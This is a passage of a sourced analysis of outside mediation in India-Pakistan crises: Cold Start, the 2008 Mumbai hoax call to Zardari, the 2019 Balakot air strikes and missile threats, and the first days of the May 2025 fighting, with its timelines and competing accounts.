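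The short-range weapons would probably alarm Washington sooner, which might help mediators by bringing American pressure on India within hours. But if Pakistan moved the weapons forward, mediators would have to get the warheads back into storage as well as get both armies to stop. The preparatory steps that have so far given outsiders some warning would also happen faster. Pakistan apparently took none of these steps in 2016, 2019 or 2025, when it already had the Nasr. But India did not send in tanks in any of those crises, so nobody knows what Pakistan would do in a ground war.

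### How much of the plan India built

Accounts of the plan's progress differ. The Arms Control Association article says that India had not actively implemented Cold Start and that the plan did not seem to be a genuine threat. If so, Pakistan built dangerous weapons in response to a plan that existed mostly on paper. The Diplomat wrote in 2018 that the army had been implementing Cold Start since 2004. According to *Two decades of India's Cold Start Doctrine*, the government has reorganised army corps and improved roads and railways near the border, both of which would speed up mobilisation.

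These accounts differ partly because India could make many of the preparations without being able to carry out the whole plan. A 2020 paper from Carnegie India argues that the army remained built for large conventional wars, so in several crises the government had to choose between starting such a war and doing very little. Both armies have reorganised again since May 2025, but India has never launched the kind of ground attack the 2004 plan called for.

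Aircraft and missiles gave India a quicker option because they can hit Pakistan without moving a strike corps. They also put no Indian troops where Pakistan could surround or attack them with a short-range nuclear weapon. Even so, before striking in 2019 and 2025, India waited three to five times as long as the Cold Start timetable allowed.

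## Mumbai, 2008: a hoax telephone call and a strike that did not come

On the evening of 26 November 2008, gunmen came ashore from small boats in Mumbai, India's financial capital. They attacked the main railway station, two luxury hotels, a café and a Jewish centre. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Attacks in Mumbai, India, and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2008), the attacks lasted about 62 hours, and about 165 people and nine gunmen died. Police captured another gunman, a Pakistani named Ajmal Kasab. India also had a recording of Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, a commander of Lashkar-e-Taiba, directing the attackers from Pakistan. Yet India did not mobilise its army or strike Pakistan.

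*The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) reconstructs the American diplomacy from interviews with US officials, so it gives a better account of what Washington did than of why India held back.

| Date | Event | Time since the attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2008 | Gunmen land in Mumbai | 0 |
| 28 November, late evening | A hoax caller threatens Pakistan's president | 2 days |
| 29 November | The siege ends; Pakistani fighters patrol with live ammunition | 3 days |
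| 3 December | Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice reaches New Delhi | 7 days |
| 7 December | Pakistan raids a Lashkar camp and arrests Lakhvi | 11 days |
| 22 December | Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, returns to Pakistan | 26 days |
| Mid-January 2009 | India signals that it would accept trials in Pakistan | About 7 weeks |
| February 2011 | A Pakistani court dismisses India's evidence | Over 2 years |

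### The call

Late on 28 November, while gunmen still held the Taj Mahal hotel, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. Zardari's staff were supposed to take a number and check with the foreign ministry and Pakistan's diplomats in India before ringing back, but they put him through. According to Dawn, Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the attackers' backers at once. In the version an American official heard, the caller said India would start a war the next day.

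Pakistan put its air force on highest alert, and on Saturday morning armed fighter jets patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. The prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani, hurried back from Lahore. The air force chief's plane flew to Delhi to collect Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who had been visiting India when the attacks began. That afternoon security officials told reporters that the next 24 to 48 hours were critical, and one raised the possibility of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Yusuf and Zeb found no public sign that the alert extended to nuclear weapons.

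### Who checked it, and how long that took

Pakistan raised the alarm with the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A foreign diplomat told a White House National Security Council staff member about the call that same Friday, when many senior American officials were away for Thanksgiving. Rice, who was at Camp David with President George W. Bush, could not reach Mukherjee by telephone and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When they finally spoke, he denied having called Zardari and asked her whether he would be away from Delhi if a war were about to start.

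The accounts disagree about when this conversation happened. Dawn puts it in the middle of the night. Nayak and Krepon, using Rice's memoir, place it on Saturday in the United States, when it was probably evening in South Asia. The Indian broadcaster Karan Thapar offers some support for the earlier time in *WikiLeaks and me* (Dawn, 2011). He told Mukherjee about the hoax on Saturday afternoon and later learned that it had kept the minister up all night. Dawn reports that calm began to return late on Saturday evening, roughly 24 hours after the call.

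India's ambassador in Islamabad asked Thapar, who knew Zardari, to assure the president privately that Mukherjee had not rung him. When Thapar did so on Sunday, Zardari replied that the call was no hoax, but that the subject was closed. Indian officials also gave the Americans conflicting accounts. On 1 December a foreign ministry official told a US diplomat that the call had taken place. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and the official corrected herself on 3 December. On 4 December, six days after the call, the US ambassador reported in U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008) that his staff now believed Mukherjee had not made it. He suspected that the official had seen notes prepared in case Zardari rang and had assumed that the two men had spoken.

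A real call that evening had made the hoax more plausible. Mukherjee had telephoned Qureshi. India said he had read out prepared points and made no threats, and Qureshi publicly called the conversation cordial. But according to Rice's memoir, quoted in NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, Mukherjee told her he had said that Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war". If her memory is right, Pakistan received a real warning within hours of the hoax.

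A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani jail over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. According to NDTV's *How a terrorist called Zardari, posing as Pranab*, he used a British-registered SIM card and first rang Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The operator made some checks and said the minister would call back. American officials also screened out an impostor, probably the same man, who tried to reach Bush and Rice. The identification relies on unnamed investigators and is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's earlier statement, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), that the call came from a verified Indian foreign ministry number. The caller may have faked the number, as Indian officials suggested.

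### Authentication as a mediator's task

Authenticating a message means establishing that it comes from its named sender and that this person speaks for the government. In 2008 India learned of the threat from "friends from third countries" (Mukherjee 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*) and sent its denial both to them and to Pakistan. The two governments could have authenticated the call directly, since they had diplomats in each other's capitals and Qureshi was still in Delhi that night. Yusuf argues that their own channels, including the official hotlines, tend to nearly break down in a crisis, which leaves the third party to carry information. A reviewer in South Asian Voices points out that his theory does not explain what happens if one rival refuses to believe what the mediator relays.

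Zardari's answer to Thapar shows how that could happen. Washington could get a denial from Mukherjee, but it could not make Zardari accept it. Pakistan probably calmed down partly because it could see no sign of an attack. On Sunday its army spokesman said the army had found no solid evidence of unusual Indian movement along the border, according to a U.S. State Department summary of the Pakistani press. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports that India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, had told the American ambassador the day before that "no one is mobilising". A mediator that can watch both armies can support a denial with what it sees.

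Checking what is genuine adds to the time needed to halt a crisis, because neither side will promise restraint while it believes the other is about to attack. In 2008 it took about a day to calm Pakistan and six days to satisfy the American embassy. The one-day delay was tolerable because neither country had fired on the other. During an exchange of missiles, several rounds of strikes could have taken place in that time. The AI-made fakes of 2025 gave mediators more to check.

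But much of the day's alarm was avoidable. Mukherjee's operator and the American switchboards stopped the impostor with ordinary checks that probably took minutes. Pakistan tightened its procedures afterwards. If leaders' offices always called back on a known number, they would prevent most such hoaxes without a mediator, though this would not help against a forged video that reaches the public first.

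### Rice's visit and the pressure on Pakistan

On Saturday 29 November, Bush's senior advisers agreed on a plan to persuade India not to use force and to press Pakistan to arrest the people responsible. They prepared no fallback. One official said he always makes his first plan work because "discussing fallbacks loses focus". They also did not consider ordering embassy families out of India, as the US ambassador had done in 2002, because that might suggest war was coming. American officials coordinated their messages most closely with Britain.

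Rice reached New Delhi on 3 December while Mullen was meeting leaders in Pakistan, and each then went on to the other country. A former White House official took India's agreement to host Rice as a sign that it would not strike while she was there or on her way. The visits therefore delayed any strike, whatever she said in the meetings. The US ambassador in New Delhi had warned of "war fever" and doubted that the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, could resist it. Indian leaders showed Rice angry newspaper articles and asked her to get Pakistan to do something that would satisfy the public.

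In Islamabad, Gilani told Rice that the attackers had nothing to do with Pakistan. She answered that either he was lying or his people were lying to him, and that Pakistan was about to stumble into a war. Zardari promised to act if anyone in Pakistan was involved. General Ashfaq Kayani, the army chief, would not admit responsibility, but Rice thought he understood that Pakistan had to account for what had happened. Senator John McCain, who arrived soon afterwards, told Pakistani editors that India might strike within days. An American diplomat thought McCain had overdramatised India's anger and that this "was useful".

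On 7 December Pakistani forces raided a Lashkar camp in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and arrested Lakhvi and another commander. They also detained Hafiz Saeed, who led the charity widely seen as Lashkar's public front. Rice thought the worst was over. American pressure may not have been the only reason Pakistan acted, since China had reportedly warned Pakistan that it would not veto United Nations sanctions on militant leaders.

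Washington also shared evidence. India let in eight agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who recovered deleted location data from a device the gunmen had left in their dinghy and traced the route back to Pakistani Kashmir. American diplomats thought the investigation slowed decisions in New Delhi and gave Singh room to wait, but some feared that proof of official Pakistani involvement would strengthen the case for a strike. Sharing also risked exposing sensitive American intelligence. In January 2009 India published some without permission, and the US ambassador complained to Mukherjee, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy New Delhi (2009).

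The danger continued after the arrests, and one American diplomat remembered the second half of December as the tensest time. Pakistan accused Indian aircraft of entering its airspace and said it had moved some troops from the Afghan border. India was holding its seasonal exercises, so American analysts had to decide whether they were watching training or preparation for war. They found none of the activity they associated with mobilisation. By early 2009 they were more confident that India would not attack.

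### Why India held back

India could have bombed Lashkar camps or launched a Cold Start-style ground attack. American officials saw problems with both. Lashkar's base at Muridke lay in crowded Punjab, the Pakistani army's heartland. Bombing it risked a conventional war, and the militants would probably have left before a strike. One official thought India would more likely have struck Pakistani Kashmir. Others doubted that India's army was ready for Cold Start, and India had already learned in 2002 what it cost to mobilise and then stand down.

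The siege also delayed any decision, because the government could hardly plan a reply while gunmen were still killing people in the hotels. Commandos from Delhi took nine and a half hours to get there. The public then directed much of its anger at India's own authorities, and the home minister resigned.

India's leaders may have disagreed about a military response. One American diplomat remembered Mukherjee pushing for one while Singh urged restraint, but Rice writes that both men told her they opposed war. Mukherjee may have exaggerated the danger to make Washington press Pakistan harder. Singh reportedly told Washington that he needed Pakistan's help and would have to act if there was a second attack. American officials also thought he wanted to avoid weakening Pakistan's new civilian government and damaging India's economy.

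Nayak and Krepon praise the American effort but conclude that it worked largely because India's leaders did not want an open-ended war. That seems right. Rice's visit and the arrests gave a reluctant prime minister reasons to wait, but there is little evidence that they dissuaded a government set on attacking.

### Restraint without justice

India does not seem to have received a formal American guarantee. One US diplomat described an "implied quid pro quo" in which India would refrain from attacking and Washington would deal with Pakistan. Another said that relying on the United States was India's plan A, B and C. Mukherjee told an American official that what little Pakistan was doing was "because of you", according to the South Asian Voices review.

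India had demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects, on a list that eventually reached 40 names. By mid-January 2009 Mukherjee was saying that fair trials in Pakistan would be enough. But Gilani had just dismissed his national security adviser for acknowledging that Kasab was Pakistani, a fact other officials confirmed within hours. In February Pakistan's interior minister conceded that Lakhvi was being investigated as the possible organiser. The Hindu later reported from a leaked cable that Menon called the progress with Pakistan "remarkable" at about this time, so India's disappointment was not immediate.

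The prosecutions then stalled. The Lahore High Court dismissed the Indian evidence, including Kasab's confession, and Saeed went free. An American official said that Saeed's house arrest had meant only that police escorted him when he went out. Washington had limited leverage because its forces in Afghanistan depended on supply routes through Pakistan, and the new president, Barack Obama, soon turned his attention to that war. According to NDTV, Menon told a senior American diplomat that they should not insult each other by pretending that Pakistan's army was uninvolved.

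India also gained from waiting. It avoided a war and built a working relationship with the FBI, and the governing Congress party won the 2009 election comfortably. A strike would not have put Lakhvi on trial either. But many Indian officials concluded that they had shown restraint and received little for it. An American diplomat said Indians had once believed that Washington had influence in Pakistan, and added, "They don't think that anymore."

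Nayak and Krepon warned that India might be readier to use force if it had no faith in American influence, and that diplomats might have less time in the next crisis. One diplomat with long experience of India told them that Singh's analytical style suited crisis management better than the style of Narendra Modi, who was then chief minister of Gujarat and became prime minister in 2014.

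## Balakot, 2019: air strikes and missile threats within two days

In September 2016, India gave up the restraint it had shown after the Mumbai attacks. Early on 18 September, gunmen killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri, near the Line of Control. On 29 September, India announced that its special forces had raided militants on the Pakistani side. (Yusuf and Zeb date the raid three days earlier, but Yusuf (2019), in *The Pulwama Crisis*, dates the raid itself to the 29th.) Indian officials privately told Washington that they wanted the matter closed, and Washington passed this on and discouraged Pakistan from hitting back. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened and took foreign ambassadors to the site to support its denial.

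Yusuf warned in 2018 that Pakistan would find it very hard to absorb a second, larger strike. India carried out such a strike in February 2019.

### From the bombing to the pilot's release

On 14 February 2019 a young Kashmiri drove a car full of explosives into a paramilitary convoy near Pulwama, in Indian-governed Kashmir, and killed about 40 people. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a Jaish training camp at Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan's air force retaliated the next day.

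Most of the times below come from *Pulwama*, a chapter of the memoir by Ajay Bisaria, who was India's ambassador to Pakistan. Delhi had called him home after the bombing, and he sat in on the foreign ministry's crisis meetings. The 9 pm entry comes from a Pakistani newspaper. The times are approximate because Pakistan is half an hour behind India.

| Date and time in 2019 | Event | Hours since the Indian air strike |
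|---|---|---|
| 14 February, 3:15 pm | Bombing at Pulwama | 11½ days before |
| 26 February, 3:30 am | Indian aircraft bomb Balakot | 0 |
| 26 February, 11:30 am | India announces the strike | 8 |
| 27 February, 9:30 am | Pakistani aircraft cross the Line of Control; Pakistan shoots down an Indian jet and captures its pilot | 30 |
| 27 February, 5:45 pm | Pakistan tells Western ambassadors that India is about to fire nine missiles | 38 |
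| 27 February, 9 pm | The hour at which Pakistan expects the missiles | 41 |
| 27 February, about midnight | Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tries to reach Modi | 44 |
| Overnight | American and British envoys tell India that the pilot will come home | About 48 |
| 28 February, afternoon | Khan announces the release | About 60 |
| 1 March, about 9 pm | Pakistan hands over the pilot at the Wagah border crossing | 90 |

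### Before the Indian strike

In the twelve days after the bombing, India sought support but did not ask anyone to mediate. Its foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, briefed envoys from 25 countries on 15 February, and India lobbied for the United Nations to list Jaish's leader, Masood Azhar, as a terrorist. India's army chief told Bisaria that a bigger attack than the 2016 raid was coming soon. Bisaria kept this from the foreign ministry because he thought the diplomats should plan without it. Most Indian diplomats therefore could not have told a foreign government what would happen next.

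Washington did little to discourage an Indian attack. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tweeted that the United States stood with India. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, reportedly told his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, that he supported India's right to defend itself. Lisa Curtis, who handled South Asia at the White House, told the Stimson Center (2022) that such statements were a mistake because people took them as approval for an attack. Pakistan asked for a call between Pompeo and its foreign minister, Qureshi, but did not get one before the strike. Yusuf blames slow bureaucracy for the delay but reports that some Pakistanis suspected Washington of giving India time to act.

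Yusuf believes that India would have found it much harder to bomb undisputed Pakistani territory if the United States had insisted on restraint. Even if he is right, India might still have done so. Modi was weeks from a general election and had promised that attacks like Uri would not go unpunished. India had also carried out its 2016 raid without seeking permission.

### Between the two air strikes

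Pompeo spoke to both foreign ministers within hours of the bombing, according to Dawn's *Mike Pompeo urges India, Pakistan to 'avoid escalation at any cost'*. He asked them to talk to each other directly and avoid further military activity. But he also described India's strike as "counter-terrorism actions" and told Qureshi to act against the terrorist groups on Pakistan's soil. American officials assured Pakistan that India did not want to go further, the same message that had worked in 2016.

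It failed this time partly because Pakistan could not deny the attack. Its military spokesman had announced the intrusion on Twitter at 5:35 am, six hours before India made an official statement. Pakistani leaders also thought that their silence in 2016 had encouraged India. On 26 February they decided to retaliate in daylight, and they did not tell Washington. According to The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025), the plan was to lock onto five targets, photograph them and drop weapons about 500 yards away, to show that Pakistan could have hit them. That account relies on unnamed Pakistani sources, but it is close to what the spokesman told reporters on the day of the strikes, that the air force had deliberately struck open ground (Crisis Group, 2019).

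Mediators had 30 hours between the strikes and used some of them, but they had nothing to offer Pakistan. They were asking it to accept the first Indian air strike on its territory since 1971, on the word of Washington, which had just publicly sided with India, while India gave nothing in return. More hours would have helped only if Washington had used them to find something that Pakistan could show its public.

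### The missile threats of 27 February

Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman flew one of the Indian jets sent to meet the Pakistani aircraft. A missile hit his MiG-21, and he ejected and landed about seven kilometres inside Pakistani-held Kashmir. His capture turned Modi's success into a political problem, because opposition politicians demanded that the government explain the loss and get him back. Gokhale told American and British diplomats that India would escalate if Pakistan harmed Varthaman.

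That afternoon the American, British and French ambassadors in Islamabad were discussing the crisis when Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, called them in. At 5:45 pm she broke off the meeting to read out a message from the army warning that India had nine missiles pointed at Pakistan and could launch them at any time that day. She asked the ambassadors to report this to their capitals and urge India to stop. One of them suggested that she tell India herself, and later that evening the foreign ministry did so through Bisaria's deputy.

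According to The News, Pakistani intelligence expected India to fire BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan's air bases at 9 pm. General Qamar Javed Bajwa, the army chief, ordered his staff to prepare missiles with conventional warheads and chose five targets in India and Indian-governed Kashmir. When General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, called to ask what was happening, Bajwa told him that Pakistan would fire two missiles for every one India fired. India did not attack at 9 pm.

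Nobody outside the two governments knows how close India came to firing. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, accounts of the number of missiles vary between six, nine and twelve, and some treat the threat as a bluff. India denied at the time that it had deployed any. Modi later told a campaign rally that Pakistan's decision to return the pilot had averted "a night of bloodshed", but as a candidate he had reasons to sound ready for war. India also reopened its airspace to civilian flights on the 27th, which would be unusual just before an exchange of missiles. Still, Bisaria calls the threat credible, and Pakistan prepared a response. Even a bluff could have caused a war if Pakistan had fired first.

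Accounts differ on how Pakistan learned of the missiles. In one version reported by Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan's own intelligence found them. In another, the US national security adviser warned Islamabad that India would strike unless Pakistan freed the pilot by a deadline. Curtis says China was also feeding Pakistan information that contributed to the escalation, but she does not say what the information was.

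Around midnight Pakistan's envoy to India, who was in Islamabad, called Bisaria to say that Khan wanted to speak to Modi. Bisaria checked, replied that Modi was not available at that hour, and offered to take an urgent message himself. Nobody called back. Overnight the American and British envoys in Delhi told Gokhale that Pakistan would return the pilot and wanted to de-escalate.

If India meant to fire at nine, mediators had a little over three hours after Janjua's announcement to prevent it. The promise that ended the crisis probably reached Delhi well after nine. Mediators therefore cannot take much credit for the absence of a strike at nine, unless Bajwa's warning reached Delhi in time through Votel's call. India held off for reasons of its own, which gave the mediators the rest of the night.

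### Pompeo's account and Bisaria's

Pompeo spent that night in Hanoi, where Trump was meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Biswas quotes the main passages of Pompeo's memoir in *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war*. An Indian "counterpart" had Pompeo woken up and told him that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike and that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing for the moment. He then reached Bajwa, who denied that Pakistan was preparing its weapons and believed that India was preparing its own. Pompeo writes that it took "a few hours", and good work by the American embassies, to convince each side that the other was not preparing a nuclear strike.

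Bisaria thinks Pompeo overstated both the danger of escalation and the American part in ending it. Bolton, who was with Pompeo in Hanoi, confirms "hours of phone calls" in his memoir, as quoted in ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'*, but he suspects the crisis passed because there had never really been one. In *Disingenuous Narratives*, Faheem, a retired Pakistani air vice marshal, also dismisses the nuclear story as Pompeo's exaggeration, so an Indian and a Pakistani account, unusually, agree on this point.

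The evidence on the nuclear danger mostly favours Bisaria. Yusuf and Zeb found no sign of nuclear preparations, and they write that Pakistani leaders did not expect India to put nuclear warheads on its missiles, although Pakistan did call a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and its military spokesman drew attention to it. But Pompeo claims only that each country feared the other was preparing for nuclear war. Bisaria is not well placed to rule that out, because he was not on the calls and had learned of the Balakot strike from social media. Dawn's *US 'prevented' South Asia nuclear war in 2019, claims Pompeo* identifies the caller as the Indian foreign minister. The minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj, and the memoir calls the caller "he", so it may have been Doval. The State Department also listed Doval among the people Pompeo had spoken to, according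 to Daily Times' *Pompeo played essential role in easing Pak-India tensions*. Doval has not confirmed the conversation in any of these accounts, so the evidence for the nuclear fear depends on Pompeo's word.

Pompeo has a better case on the American role, and much of the evidence for it comes from Bisaria's own chapter. American and British diplomats carried India's warnings to the Pakistani army and brought back the news about the pilot. When Bisaria returned to Islamabad in March, his instructions included thanking the United States, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for helping to defuse the tension.

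### The Gulf states and China

In earlier crises, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had mainly been friends Pakistan could turn to, but in 2019 they had money at stake in both countries. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited Pakistan and then India in the days after the Pulwama bombing. South Asian Voices' *Gulf Mediation during the Pulwama Crisis* reports that the Saudis had recently promised about $20 billion of investment in Pakistan and up to $100 billion in India, and that the Emirates had pledged Pakistan a $6.2 billion support package. Pakistan was also negotiating a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which gave it reason to listen to lenders, and it had less reason to trust Washington because it thought the Americans were taking India's side.

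The essay describes the Gulf mediation as late. The Saudi foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, carried a message from the crown prince to both capitals in the first week of March, after the pilot had returned home. But some of the mediation took place earlier, by telephone. A Rediff column of 1 March credited both Gulf states with using their influence on Pakistan, and Pakistan's information minister thanked their crown princes.

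The News claims that Bajwa proposed releasing the pilot after taking calls on the morning of 28 February from "an important Muslim country" and a friendly country to the north, presumably China. This conflicts with Bisaria's timeline, in which the American and British envoys had already told India overnight that the pilot would be returned. Either the calls only confirmed an earlier decision, or the envoys passed on a hope as a promise. India prefers to credit its missile threat, while Pakistan says it acted voluntarily to give Modi a way out. All of these could have influenced Bajwa, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

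China's role is the hardest to judge. China urged restraint and offered to send a deputy minister to both capitals, but India politely declined. It also kept blocking the UN listing of Azhar until 1 May, when a renewed US effort succeeded.

### Did outsiders arrive too late?

*How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* argues that the main military actions were over by the time outsiders had fully mobilised, and uses 2019 as evidence that new weapons are leaving less room for diplomacy. Every bomb had indeed fallen before Washington began to press both sides equally. South Asian Voices' *Pulwama, Balakot, and the Evolving Role of Third Parties in India-Pakistan Crises* also criticises American engagement as late and lopsided, though it notes that US officials say they were working privately from the start.

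But the essay on technology puts Pakistan's first reply on the same day as India's strike, which removes the 30 hours in which Pompeo was making calls. Outsiders had twelve days before the strike. They were slow to restrain India because they sympathised with it, and they failed to restrain Pakistan because they had little to offer. Neither failure was due to lack of time. The most dangerous step, an exchange of missiles, had not happened when the air battle ended, and outsiders were heavily involved by then.

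Speed mattered on the evening of 27 February, when mediators may have had three hours to act. Curtis recalls the crisis escalating so quickly that officials needed a plan ready to "pull off the shelf" instead of long meetings between departments. Coordination was also harder at the Pentagon because one regional command dealt with India and another with Pakistan.

### What luck contributed

Varthaman survived being shot down and then a beating by villagers before Pakistani soldiers took him away. If he had died, India would have been just as humiliated and had a stronger reason to fire, and Pakistan would have had nobody to send back. His capture had largely created the pressure for missile strikes, and returning him was the easiest way to relieve it. Mediators controlled none of this and could hardly have devised a concession that suited both governments as well.

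Few people died, partly by luck and partly by design. Satellite images suggested that India's bombs had mostly hit trees, and India's foreign minister later acknowledged that no Pakistani citizen had died. Yusuf suspects that India may have intended to do little damage. Pakistan says its own strikes missed on purpose, but it dropped weapons 500 yards from an ammunition dump, which left little room for error. Pakistani sources also claim that their air chief ordered his pilots not to attack three more Indian jets that were in range.

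During the air battle, Indian ground forces shot down one of their own helicopters. In the confusion, India could easily have counted it as another loss to Pakistan and felt it had more to avenge.

Even the announcement of the pilot's release nearly went wrong. Khan spoke to parliament without notes on 28 February, complained about India, and sat down without mentioning the pilot. Gokhale and Bisaria, watching on television in Delhi, were about to start making calls when Qureshi prompted Khan, who stood up again and said Pakistan would send the pilot home.

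## Four days in May 2025

Six years after Balakot, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April 2025, setting off another crisis. Most of the dead were tourists, and many survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. On 7 May India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries fought for almost four days before their armies agreed by telephone to stop.

The best reconstruction of those days is still Clary's Stimson Center study, published 18 days after the ceasefire. Clary called it a first rough draft and expected it to need correction. Modi and several Indian generals have since said more, especially about the last morning. Pakistan's military has also said a good deal, but Clary found no evidence for many of its claims.

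The table uses Indian time. Pakistan is half an hour behind, and Washington was nine and a half hours behind. Commentators usually count 88 hours of fighting, from about 1 am on 7 May to 5 pm on 10 May. Most of the times come from Clary. The time of the Nur Khan blast comes from Shah, Shahzad and colleagues, who interviewed 14 people for Reuters, and the time of the agreement comes from the Indian foreign secretary's statement, printed in The Wire.

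| Indian time, May 2025 | Event | Hours since the first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, about 1 am | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir | 0 |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan begins drone attacks, by India's account | About 24 |
| 8 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars | About 30 |
| 9 May, 12:30 am | Fox News broadcasts Vance's "none of our business" interview | 47½ |
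| 9 May, 9:30 pm | Vance speaks to Modi | 68½ |
| 10 May, soon after midnight | India apparently shoots down a Pakistani missile over Sirsa | About 71 |
| 2:40–3 am | India hits Nur Khan air base | About 74 |
| 5:30 am | Pakistan announces its own operation | 76½ |
| 8 am | Pakistan says its nuclear authority will meet | 79 |
| 8:30 am | Washington announces Rubio's call with General Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief | 79½ |
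| 9:15 am | Pakistan's Director General of Military Operations tries the hotline and gets no answer | 80 |
| About 10 am | India's top officer approves a strike on Sargodha, by his own account | 81 |
| About 11:30 am | Washington announces Rubio's call with the Indian foreign minister | 82½ |
| 1:15 pm | The two Directors General speak briefly | 84 |
| 3:35 pm | They agree to stop | 86½ |
| 5 pm | The halt takes effect | 88 |
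| 5:25 pm | Trump announces it | 88½ |

### Before the first strikes

On 29 April, a week after the attack, Modi met his military chiefs. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior officer, later recalled that Modi told them to "do it at your own time", but to avoid failure and bring back evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *'Big lesson for Pakistan'* (2026). Before the first strike, the politicians therefore took about seven days to decide and the forces took eight to prepare, and better planning software could have shortened only the preparation.

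Foreign governments spent little of this time trying to restrain India. Because Pakistan had a history of backing militants, most of them accepted India's claim that Pakistan was responsible, although India had published little evidence. According to Clary, people were debating what form India's attack would take and how large it would be. India had also suspended the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan said that diverting the water would be an act of war.

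Pakistan tried to open a channel by making the head of its intelligence service, Lieutenant General Asim Malik, its national security adviser. This gave Ajit Doval a counterpart to talk to. It also gave a direct Pakistani contact to Rubio, who was also acting as Trump's national security adviser. It is unclear how much anyone used the channel. Indian diplomats said the link between Malik and Doval was one of three that helped, according to the BBC's *How backchannels and US mediators pulled India and Pakistan back* (2025), but Pakistan's military said during the fighting that the two men had not spoken directly.

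### The first night and a refused call

Modi later told parliament that India's first strikes lasted 22 minutes. Seven of the nine targets were in or near Kashmir. The other two were Muridke and Bahawalpur, where Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed are based. Both towns are deep in Punjab, where many had thought India would not dare to strike. India avoided Pakistani military targets and called the attack "non-escalatory". Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, and India said they killed over 100 terrorists.

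India probably lost aircraft because it avoided military targets and so did not attack Pakistan's air defences first. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and Clary found evidence for up to four losses. According to Chauhan, as reported in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), the chiefs originally planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and artillery. But Modi wanted something "big", and the defence minister insisted on striking Bahawalpur, which only the air force could reach.

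Clary thinks the crisis could have ended that day. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan could show that it had inflicted losses in return. India's Director General of Military Operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, contacted his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May. Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the approach and said a severe response was coming, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor*. Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, gives a similar account in The Standard's *Pakistan Did Not Request Ceasefire*, but calls India's approach a request for a ceasefire. He said Pakistan had promised to reply only after it retaliated.

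Each government says the other was the first to ask for a halt. Together, their accounts suggest that India got in touch on 7 May and Pakistan on 10 May. The two armies could contact each other from the first day, but Pakistan was not ready to stop.

### Two nights of drones

After a fairly quiet day, Pakistan sent drones and missiles towards 15 places in northern and western India, according to the Indian government. Pakistan denied it. Clary accepts that the attacks happened because videos show Indian air defences firing on two successive nights, though he found no pictures of drone debris from those two mornings. Indian newspapers reported that most of the drones were cheap and basic, and they may have been meant to clutter Indian radar screens and probe the defences.

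India replied on the morning of 8 May with Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which home in on radar signals, and said it had knocked out an air-defence radar in Lahore. Pakistan reported attacks or interceptions at 11 places and four wounded soldiers. Pakistan denied the attack that India said it was answering, which made the reply look like a new attack. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have thought the reply disproportionate, since Pakistan had aimed at fairly small cities and India had hit Lahore and Karachi, the two largest in Pakistan. The same exchange followed the next night.

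These rounds did little visible damage, but every radar India destroyed made a larger air attack easier. A mediator who judged the danger by the damage would have missed this. Most of the deaths were probably along the Line of Control, where shelling killed more than 50 people.

In a Fox interview during this phase, Vance said that Washington would use diplomatic channels but that America "can't tell the Indians to lay down their arms". The interview aired 21 hours before he spoke to Modi.

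### What alarmed Washington, and when

Trump administration officials told CNN that they received alarming intelligence on the morning of 9 May, Washington time. Treene reported in *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks* that the intelligence led Vance, Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to become more involved. Vance told Trump the plan and spoke to Modi at noon.

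Other accounts date the alarm later. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) cites New York Times reporting that top officials became particularly concerned after the strike on Nur Khan. The Wire dated the intelligence to Friday evening in Washington, which would also put it after the strike, but its source was a CNN report that gives the time as Friday morning.

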